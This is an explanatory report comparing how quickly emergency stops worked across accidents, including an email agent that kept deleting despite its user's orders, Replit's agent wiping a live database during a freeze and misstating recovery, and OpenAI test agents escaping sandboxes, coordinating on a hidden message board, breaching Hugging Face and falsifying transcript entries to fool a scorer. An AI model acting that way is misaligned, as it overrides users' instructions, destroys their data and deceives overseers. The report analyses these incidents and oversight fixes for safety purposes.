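OpenClaw had a stop command that users could send from the chat. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* explains that commands are handled by the Gateway, the program on the user's computer that connects the messaging apps to the agent. A command therefore does not depend on the model to carry it out. An early help entry, OpenClaw's *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, told users to send "/stop" to abort the current run immediately.

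Certain plain words also worked. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change in the 25 February release, shows the old and new rules. Under the old rule, the Gateway compared the whole message with six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It ignored capitalization, but any extra word or punctuation mark prevented a match. The table applies the old rule and the rule in the new release to Yue's three orders and to three messages she did not send.

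| Message | Sent by Yue | Stopped a run before | Stops a run since 25 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop! | No | No | Yes |
| Do not do that | 6:01 | No | Yes |
| Stop don't do anything | 6:02 | No | Yes |
| STOP OPENCLAW | 6:03 | No | Yes |
| Stop deleting my email | No | No | No |

Any message that failed the comparison went to the model as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), documentation from early January, lists "collect" as the default setting for such messages. Under this setting, the Gateway holds messages that arrive while the agent is working and delivers them together after the run ends. A copy of the page in openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, lists the same default. With that setting, the model would not have received Yue's orders until it had finished deleting.

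Ordinary messages did wait in a queue, as some explanations of the failure say, but a recognised stop word did not have to. Yue's messages also went through the chat that the agent read as input, but this does not fully explain why they failed, because the single word "stop" would have gone through the same chat without having to wait in the queue. The design flaw was that one chat carried both commands to the program and remarks to the model, and only the exact wording distinguished them.

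This account assumes that Yue used the default settings and a version with the old list, but neither her settings nor her version is public. It is also uncertain whether "stop" would have ended everything. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, users have to end background processes separately, by asking the agent to run a kill command. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop was running in the background, aborting the run might have left it going. In June 2026, Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for another gap, in which "/stop" did nothing while the program was compacting a long conversation at a user's request. There is no sign that this affected Yue.

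### Asking the model and ending the program

An agent's run is a loop:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model returns a command, such as one that deletes 20 emails.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The program returns to step 1, unless the model has replied that the task is finished.

Suppose each pass takes 10 seconds and deletes 20 emails, and the agent has 600 to delete. The user objects after 25 seconds, during the third pass.

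| What the user does | What has to work | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary message that the program holds until the run ends | Nothing can stop the run | 600 |
| Sends an ordinary message that the program passes on after the current command | The model must comply | 60 if it does, up to 600 if not |
| Sends a recognised stop command | The program must recognise it and abort the run | 40 to 60 |
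| Reaches the computer a minute later and ends the program | The operating system must end it | 160 to 180 |

An ordinary message stops the deletions only if the model reads it and then outputs something other than another delete command. A stop command bypasses the model but still relies on the program that runs the loop. Ending that program from outside relies on neither the model nor the program, because the operating system can end a program that is not reading its messages.

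In this example, the user loses 120 more emails by going to the computer than by sending the stop command, and going to the computer works only if the user is nearby. The same problem arises when a control-room operator is out of the room. A user can avoid the run across the house by setting up remote access to the computer. The how-to site All Things How distinguishes the chat command "/stop", which ends the agent's current session, from "openclaw gateway stop", which someone types on the computer itself to shut down the Gateway.

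Yue was right to end all the processes, because ending the program alone can miss one that the agent started separately. Ending them does not bring back deleted emails, but a stopped email agent does no further harm, so she had no reason to hesitate. Nothing in her screenshots suggests that the agent acted to avoid being stopped, which is the behavior that experiments on shutdown resistance test for.

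### What OpenClaw changed

Version 2026.2.24 came out two days after Yue's post. It added stop words in several other languages, and its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of a message that now works. The notes do not mention Yue, but the list of stop phrases now includes all three of her orders, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The developers seem to have hesitated over "do not do that". Their first version of the change included a test to confirm that the phrase would not stop a run, but the release made it a stop phrase.

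A message must still match an entry on the list exactly, so "Stop deleting my email" remains an ordinary message. Under a looser rule that ended the run on any message containing "stop", a user who wrote "stop putting newsletters in the work folder" would end the job when they only wanted to correct it. "Wait" was on the old list but is missing from the current one in the FAQ, perhaps for this reason, although OpenClaw gives no explanation. For an agent that can delete things, a few unnecessary stops seem acceptable, because the user can start it again.

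With a button, the user doesn't have to word a stop command correctly. OpenClaw's web control page already had a button labelled "Stop" before the change, but Yue was sending her instructions through a messaging app.

The developers also changed how the Gateway treats ordinary messages. A later version of the documentation, OpenClaw's *Command queue*, lists the default as "steer", which passes new messages to the model during a run. The messages arrive only after the commands already running have finished, as in the second row of the table above, and the model can still carry on.

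### How reliable the account is

The evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. No independent investigator has examined the computer, and news reports based on the same posts disagree on basic facts. Dataconomy reported more than 200 deleted emails, and IBTimes UK reported thousands. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agents had deleted the entire inbox. IBTimes UK called the emails professional, and Tom's Hardware called them personal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single news article, records only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails.

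The best available figure for the number of emails affected is "hundreds". It comes from the agent's own reply in the screenshots, which described the emails it had "bulk-trashed and archived", and it is a summary rather than a count. The reply suggests that most of the harm was reversible, because archived emails stay in the account and Gmail, the service named in the agent's commands, normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days.

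PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real, since the obvious thing to try was the word "stop" on its own. But people used to talking to an agent in sentences may well do the same when something goes wrong. The code also supports Yue's account, because the old list would have missed the orders she says had no effect. Someone who knew the software could still have invented the story, but this match makes an invention less likely.

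Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the test inbox. The NTSB saw similar complacency in the operator of Uber's test car.

### Replit's live database

A coding agent had already ignored a written instruction in July 2025, with more serious consequences. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did so by rolling the database back. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

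Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not change code. Separate databases protect the live data even if an agent ignores a freeze, because the agent can delete only the development copy. OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases helps only a user who has noticed the trouble and types one of them. Yue could have had protection closer to Replit's if she had let her agent read her email but not delete it. The agent could still have suggested what to remove, but it could not have deleted anything even after losing the instruction to wait.

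## OpenAI's evaluation runs and the Hugging Face intrusion (2026)

Summer Yue tried to stop her agent as soon as she saw what it was doing. In June 2026, however, OpenAI staff investigated agents that were misusing an internal server during a test and advised that there was no need to stop them. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

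The main record is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released its own findings the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Instead, it relied on running each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to cut the agent off from the internet and from other agents. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent,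 and some came from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents given one of these often looked for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software, and later used the server to get out of their isolation. Agents in other training runs had been leaving messages there since 12 May.

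### The decisions

The table follows OpenAI's timeline, with times in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
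| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken control of the server | OpenAI takes the server offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None, because nobody notices |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | The security tool raises another alert | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
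| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI blocks the test from running at all |

By 27 June the responders had worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff thought the run could continue.

The agents caused the outage that led to the July repair. They had controlled the server since 26 June, and their heavy use made it fail late on 4 July. OpenAI withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used, and had a new server running by 1:16 a.m. on 6 July. An agent reached the internet through the new server at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, just under 47 hours later.

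METR found that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 had used it by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had many more agents to stop than it would have had on the evening of 8 July. The attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face cut the agents off, because many of the agents' runs had ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

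Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found its connection to the intrusion only after the 19 July alert about its agents attacking its own systems.

### The intervals

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team notices the agents' activity (about 26 May) | Alert on 27 June | 32 days |
| Alert on 27 June | Server taken offline on 5 July | 8 days |
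| Alert on 27 June | First breach of Hugging Face (11 July, 4:38 a.m.) | 14 days |
| Evaluations resume on 7 July | First breach of Hugging Face | 4 days |
| First breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI starts stopping the runs (19 July, 5:37 p.m.) | 8 days 13 hours |
| Alert on 19 July (12:03 p.m.) | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI had a way to stop the runs, and it describes no difficulty in using it on 19 July. No new ExploitGym runs could start by the end of 20 July, at most 36 hours after the alert. The 14 days between the June alert and the first breach were about nine times as long.

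Even five and a half hours was too long to protect OpenAI itself. At 2:43 p.m. on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

Stopping the model took much longer than stopping the test. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of research models, but they found another copy still running on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

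Ending the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. The runs that attacked it started on 7 July or later, so OpenAI would also have had to hold back new runs until it understood what the agents were doing. The research model had also done some of its training while it could reach the message board and the internet, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its rule-breaking. The decision to resume on 7 July was therefore at least as important as the advice of 27 June.

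### Why nobody stopped the runs

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed, or why it mattered. But an internal team had seen agents using it about 40 days earlier, and responders had identified it again on 27 June.

Press reports of OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference differ slightly. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post them. Both versions could be true if the engineers who rebuilt the server knew about the messages and their leaders did not. The repair would have closed the old message board as a side effect, because it withdrew the credentials that agents used to write to it.

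Responders also treated the agents' activity as a security fault. They found and closed the weakness in the server, replaced the credentials and told the software's maker. This is sound practice against an outside attacker, who may need weeks to find another way in. But the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and within two days OpenAI was again running tests with the same kind of agent, the same unsolvable tasks and a rebuilt version of the same server. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Without them, the agents would have had much less reason to cheat, whichever route they had found.

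The July repair therefore closed one route but left the cause in place, much as Knight Capital's rollback did while its router was still sending orders. In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "utterly insane" to let the models continue training after the server was fixed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warning that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

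The on-call staff's advice is easier to defend than the decision to resume. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so an alert about suspicious network activity looks much like what a normal run would produce. The staff probably also trusted the sandbox to contain the agents, and they could not know that it would fail two weeks later. But they had found agents working together when each was supposed to be alone, a sign that the isolation had already failed.

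Pressure to finish the tests may also have mattered. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation. Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards comes from the employees. The warning was about monitoring in general, so it does not explain the advice of 27 June, but the executives' reply suggests that staff had reason to expect a stop to be unwelcome.

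### Could OpenAI have acted in May?

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outside researchers have since found a signal that predates those OpenAI emphasised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found signs of agents probing Hugging Face from 13 May. He said the agents had used two hijacked user accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. There was no evidence that the agents got in.

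OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May. Its technical report mentions an agent using someone else's Hugging Face credential that day to look for a missing file, but the researchers told Reuters the probing went further. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the probing could have prevented the July intrusion. That is plausible but hard to test, because OpenAI noticed other misbehaviour later in May and carried on.

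### OpenAI's explanation and METR's findings

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. METR's evidence suggests that the messages were important. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and still took part.

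The evidence that such events are rare is weaker. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a similar group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face attack may still be exceptional in scale, but agents were leaving their permitted environment often enough that responders had reason to plan for it.

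OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. They wrongly expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained the answers honestly, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool that check. An agent that already has the answer may therefore go on breaking rules, so a rise in test scores would be a poor signal for when to stop it.

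OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' records, and this matters more for future stops. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw to falsify a record of actions had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave it, roughly 7 per cent. The falsified entries it noticed were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, never people. Both statements can be true only if the monitors' logs differ from METR's transcripts. If they are the same, a monitor that relies on them could miss activity that should trigger a stop.

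METR could not check the decisions to continue, because OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were outside the agreed scope. The account of 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the report.

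A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for NTSB-style access, if necessary by law. METR itself wants something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from the major developers, and wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones and to be able to run the models involved. An air crash investigator would have interviewed the on-call staff about 27 June and published their reasons.

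### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI immediately paused some of its work and announced new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It had previously monitored some uses of its models closely, but not every training run or evaluation that involved tools. It now requires monitoring for all of these if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated systems examine the model's internal activity, its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works (its chain of thought). The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

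The rule for stopping has two time limits:

1. Once the monitoring system picks up something worrying, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
2. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

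If both steps take as long as the rule allows, the pause comes an hour after the system first detects the activity. A person still has to trigger it. In late August OpenAI was working on an automatic stop that would end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond.

The most important change is that doubt now leads to a pause. On 27 June the on-call staff apparently thought they needed a reason to stop. Under the new rule they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong to continue, which they could not have had because they had already confirmed that the agents were using the message board. The rule would still have applied only if someone had classed the alert as a serious breach, and the alert came from a network security tool, not from the kind of monitoring the rule describes.

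On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come by 12:33 p.m., more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. But responders did not know at first that the alert came from ExploitGym runs, so they would have had to pause a lot of other work. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by task, agent type or type of work. It also plans to specify which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who has the right to pause or end a run.

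OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied in detail. An alert also would not have guaranteed a stop, since staff had received one two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

The rule also creates more work for staff. If the monitors raised ten false top-priority alerts a day and each took half an hour to clear, three teams would spend five hours a day on them. Staff under that pressure could start clearing alerts too quickly, or argue for a looser definition of a serious breach. This is most likely in tests of hacking ability, because the permitted work there looks most like an attack.

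### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its technical report, a research agent used a configuration error to reach the internet from a training run that was supposed to be offline. It then contacted an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI called this the first breakout of its kind since July.

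This time OpenAI stopped more than the run in question, pausing work involving tools on its most capable models, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, whereas in July OpenAI had restarted its evaluations two days after taking the server offline. The longer pause is good evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. It is weaker evidence about the 30-minute limits, because press reports give the length of the pause but not the time between the first alert and the stop.

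OpenAI also looked for other escape routes before it restarted. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models try to escape. After July, OpenAI had kept a few connected services for purposes such as logging and authentication. According to Business Standard, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services that gave them limited internet access. If OpenAI had fixed only the error behind the September breakout and restarted, as it had in July, those routes would have remained open. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

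The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and it comes from tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified this. Such a gap would make the 30-minute rule ineffective even if everyone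 followed it, because the clock starts only when the monitoring system detects something.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. It also requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before release. It had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own standards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The decision to pause a run therefore remains OpenAI's own, as it was on 27 June.

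## Time available and time needed, compared across the cases

OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board for weeks before anyone stopped the runs, while CME's software paused trading within milliseconds. The table compares these intervals across the cases. Figures marked (a) are calculated from recorded times, and those marked (e) are estimates that need further assumptions.

The third column gives the latest moment someone could have started a successful stop, so it already allows for the time the stop takes to work. For the overfilling tank, that moment came 130 seconds after the alarm, because the valve needed the remaining 20 seconds to close.

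| Case | First detectable sign | Last moment for a useful stop | Time available | Time taken | Step that used up the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash pause | E-mini starts its last 6-point fall | Buy orders run out | 18 ms (e) | 5 ms | None |
| Uber test car | Sensors detect the pedestrian, 5.6 s before impact | 2.2 s before impact (e) | 3.4 s (e) | 5.4 s (a) | Deciding: the software kept reclassifying her |
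| Cruise robotaxi | Car hits the pedestrian | Car starts to pull over | Not established | Nobody stopped it; it dragged her for about 3.5 s (e) | Deciding: the software chose to pull over |
| Ethiopian 302 | MCAS first activates | MCAS activates for the fourth time | 3 min 21 s (e) | 38 s | Taking effect: the stabilizer stayed out of balance |
| Lion Air 610 | MCAS first activates | Start of the last minute | 8½ min (e) | The crew never stopped it | Deciding: the crew did not identify the fault |
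| Deepwater Horizon | Well returns too much fluid, 9:10 p.m. | Probably before 9:43 p.m. (e) | Probably under 33 min (e) | 33 min to the first attempt (a) | Noticing |
| Knight Capital | Error emails, 8:01 a.m. | First unwanted trade, 9:30 a.m. | 89 min (a) | 134 min (a) | Noticing until 9:30, then deciding |
| Yue's email agent | Yue notices activity, 6:00 p.m. | None, as each minute cost more email | No fixed limit | More than 3 min (a) | Carrying out |
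| OpenAI's test runs | Staff see the message board, about 26 May | First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | 46 days (a) | 54 days (a) | Deciding |

The table has no row for the bypassed factory guards because there is no interval to measure when a guard is switched off. For the two airliners, timing starts when MCAS first moved the stabilizer, although the faulty sensor readings began earlier.

The longest time available was about 200 million times the shortest, yet only the case with the shortest time ended with a stop that came in time. In most of the other cases, a stop was physically possible, but people or software used up the available time before making it.

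The first signs, such as the emails at Knight, are easier to recognize in hindsight. The last moments for a stop are also less exact than the table suggests, because some harm builds up gradually. Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average after 9:30, so a stop at 9:40 would have been too late to prevent all of the loss but would have prevented most of it.

### How quickly drivers take back control

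Most measurements of how long people need to take over from a machine come from driving simulators. The car drives itself until it sounds an alert or a hazard appears, and researchers time the driver's first braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. The averages for each condition had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which does not show how much individual drivers differ.

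Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of the difference came from what the drivers were doing and how much time they had. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task without a handheld device added 0.29. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. They took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time, probably because they used it to check the mirrors and settle into position.

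In the Tempe crash, Volvo's own system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. The model in the meta-analysis predicts an average response time of about 2.2 seconds for an urgent situation with an audible alert and a driver looking at a screen, or 1.6 seconds if the driver's job was to watch the road. That would have left between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds, and the car needed about 1.2 seconds to avoid the collision even with its hardest braking. An average driver who relied on the warning would therefore still have hit the pedestrian, though at a lower speed. In the simulations, Volvo's automatic braking did more than its warning to prevent the collision.

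Some cars on sale give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, the takeover request came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did.

Response times vary much more when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers to take over during ordinary motorway driving. Claims Journal (2017) reports that the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers busy with another task took longer.

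### Pilots who expect a failure and pilots who do not

Surprise delays responses even among professionals. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, once when they knew it was coming and once when they thought they were about to test an illusion. Their first response took 2.02 seconds on average when they expected the stall and 4.12 seconds when they did not. Sixteen of the 20 pilots correctly began by pushing the nose down when they expected the stall, but only six did when surprised.

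The researchers had also distracted the surprised pilots with a question just as the stall began, so surprise may not account for the whole delay. But all the pilots had practised stall recoveries shortly beforehand, unlike a crew on a normal flight. All 20 recovered safely.

Pilots take much longer to respond when they have to diagnose a failure themselves than when an alert names it. *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight airline pilots with eight test pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. When an alert named the problem, both groups took between 4 and 5.5 seconds on average to respond. When blocked sensors gave false airspeed readings and the pilots had to work out what was wrong, the test pilots took 23.4 seconds and the airline pilots 42.6 seconds. These times are not quite comparable, because the researchers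 timed the airspeed failure until the pilot had levelled the aircraft, which includes some flying as well as thinking.

Boeing's assumed response time of about four seconds is close to the results for a named fault, but no alert on the 737 MAX named MCAS. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches after 38 seconds, similar to the airline pilots' 42.6 seconds. A strong startle can also impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to earlier research cited in a Flight Safety Foundation article on a simulator study of 40 two-pilot crews.

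### Watching for something that rarely happens

Takeover experiments mostly begin with an alert or an obvious hazard. Without one, the operator has to notice the trouble, and people get worse at this the longer they watch. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the thing to look for is rare, as when supervising a machine that nearly always works. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* reports second-hand that detections fall by 15 per cent after 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

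A 15 per cent loss would not explain why the crews and staff in these cases missed so much. The rarity of the hazards may matter more. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) reports that people who get only a brief glimpse of a road scene often miss rare hazards.

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, in which people missed far fewer rare targets when asked to pick out the item most like the target every time, whether or not a target was there. The method gives the watcher something to do on every trial, but it is unclear how well it would work for someone watching a continuous process.

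People who stay active can still fail to notice a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A supervisor's confidence would therefore be a poor sign of whether anyone had noticed the problem.

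### Why the average misleads

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, point out that takeover times are typically right-skewed: most people respond fairly quickly, and a few take very much longer. A system that allows only the average time will fail the slow ones. Suppose that 100 drivers respond to a clear alarm as follows:

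| Drivers | Response time |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 s |
| 30 | 2 s |
| 15 | 3 s |
| 10 | 5 s |
| 5 | 12 s |

The average is

(40 × 1.5 + 30 × 2 + 15 × 3 + 10 × 5 + 5 × 12) ÷ 100 = 2.75 s

This is close to the average in the meta-analysis, but the spread is invented. Suppose a confusing alarm adds two seconds to everyone's response, roughly the delay Landman and colleagues measured in surprised pilots.

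| Time allowed | Distance at 44 mph | Drivers in time, clear alarm | Drivers in time, confusing alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 s (the average) | 54 m | 70 | 0 |
| 5 s | 98 m | 95 | 85 |
| 12 s | 236 m | 100 | 95 |

If the designer allows the average time drivers need, 30 in 100 are late even with a clear alarm, and all of them are late with a confusing one. If the designer allows five seconds, nearly twice the average, 5 in 100 are late with a clear alarm and 15 with a confusing one. To give the slowest drivers enough time, the car has to detect the hazard more than 200 metres away.

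Real accidents may come from people who are slower still, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results cannot show how much time would be safe. Eriksson and Stanton likewise criticise designers for using only average or median values.

Liang and colleagues found, however, that outcomes improve when drivers have some time to spare but get worse when they have far too much, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long the driver will need and adding a margin. That could work when the car can detect that the driver is holding a phone, but it depends on the car assessing the driver correctly.

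Simulator studies cannot establish how large the margin should be. Participants know that they are in no danger, which may slow their responses, and that something is likely to happen, which may speed them up. Zhang and colleagues also note that the averages leave out people who never responded. Liang and colleagues report that times from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In aviation, MITRE, a US research organisation, says the industry has lacked broad measurements of how pilots respond to safety problems on commercial flights and has based its designs on estimates and rules of thumb.

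### Too little time for any person

The last second in Tempe and the last milliseconds before the market pause were too short for a person to notice, decide and act. Better training or a clearer alarm would not have helped. The remedy is an automatic stop, or a change that makes the danger develop more slowly. Uber made both changes when it resumed testing.

The Tempe crash is relevant to this comparison only for that last second. An attentive driver would have had about 2.6 seconds to start braking after the car left the bend. That is less than the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, but enough for someone already watching the road.

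### Enough time, spent on diagnosis

Knight's engineers and the Lion Air crew had minutes in which a stop would have helped, but they used them to look for the cause. The remedy is to let people stop a system before they understand what is wrong. At Knight, a written instruction to disconnect could have allowed this. The A320 pilots responded much faster to named faults, so an alert naming the stabilizer fault would probably have spared the MAX pilots much of the diagnosis.

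Naming faults helps only with the faults that designers anticipated. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, that advanced aircraft can now enter too many states for checklists to cover them all. This makes a stop that works whatever the cause more valuable, but the stop must leave the system in a condition that people can handle. The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS and still could not trim the aircraft by hand.

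The Deepwater Horizon's crew lost time at an earlier step because they did not notice that more fluid was flowing out of the well than into it. An instrument that compared the two flows and raised an alarm would have addressed that, provided the crew had not diverted the flow around it.

### Ample time and no decision to stop

OpenAI staff could already stop the runs and had weeks to do it, so faster reactions or a better button would not have helped. They lacked a reason to act that did not depend on someone's judgement at the time. The remedy is a rule, set in advance, for who must stop the system and what happens if they are unsure. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule is of this kind, as was the power limit on the rig that disconnected in 2006.

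The case of Yue's email agent fits none of these patterns. Within a minute or so, she noticed the trouble and decided to stop the agent, but the stop she tried did not work. Only a more dependable control, or one within reach, would have helped her.

### Do automatic stops only move the error?

People choose what triggers an automatic stop, so they may just make their mistake earlier. The cases support this objection, since MCAS and Cruise's pullover software both caused harm by acting automatically, and China's market breaker probably did too. A mistake in a trigger also affects every copy of the system, while one operator's mistake usually affects one machine.

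Engineers can look for errors in a trigger beforehand, without the time pressure of an emergency. Some triggers are much easier to get right than others. CME's software measured the price movement it was meant to limit, and a limit on Knight's positions would have measured the exposure itself. Uber's software had to interpret what its sensors detected, which is harder.

The cost of a false stop also matters. Suppose that a person misses 1 real fault in 10 and an automatic device misses 1 in 100, but the device also stops the system wrongly ten times for every real fault. For each fault, the device prevents 0.09 more accidents than the person would, at the cost of ten false stops. It is worth having if

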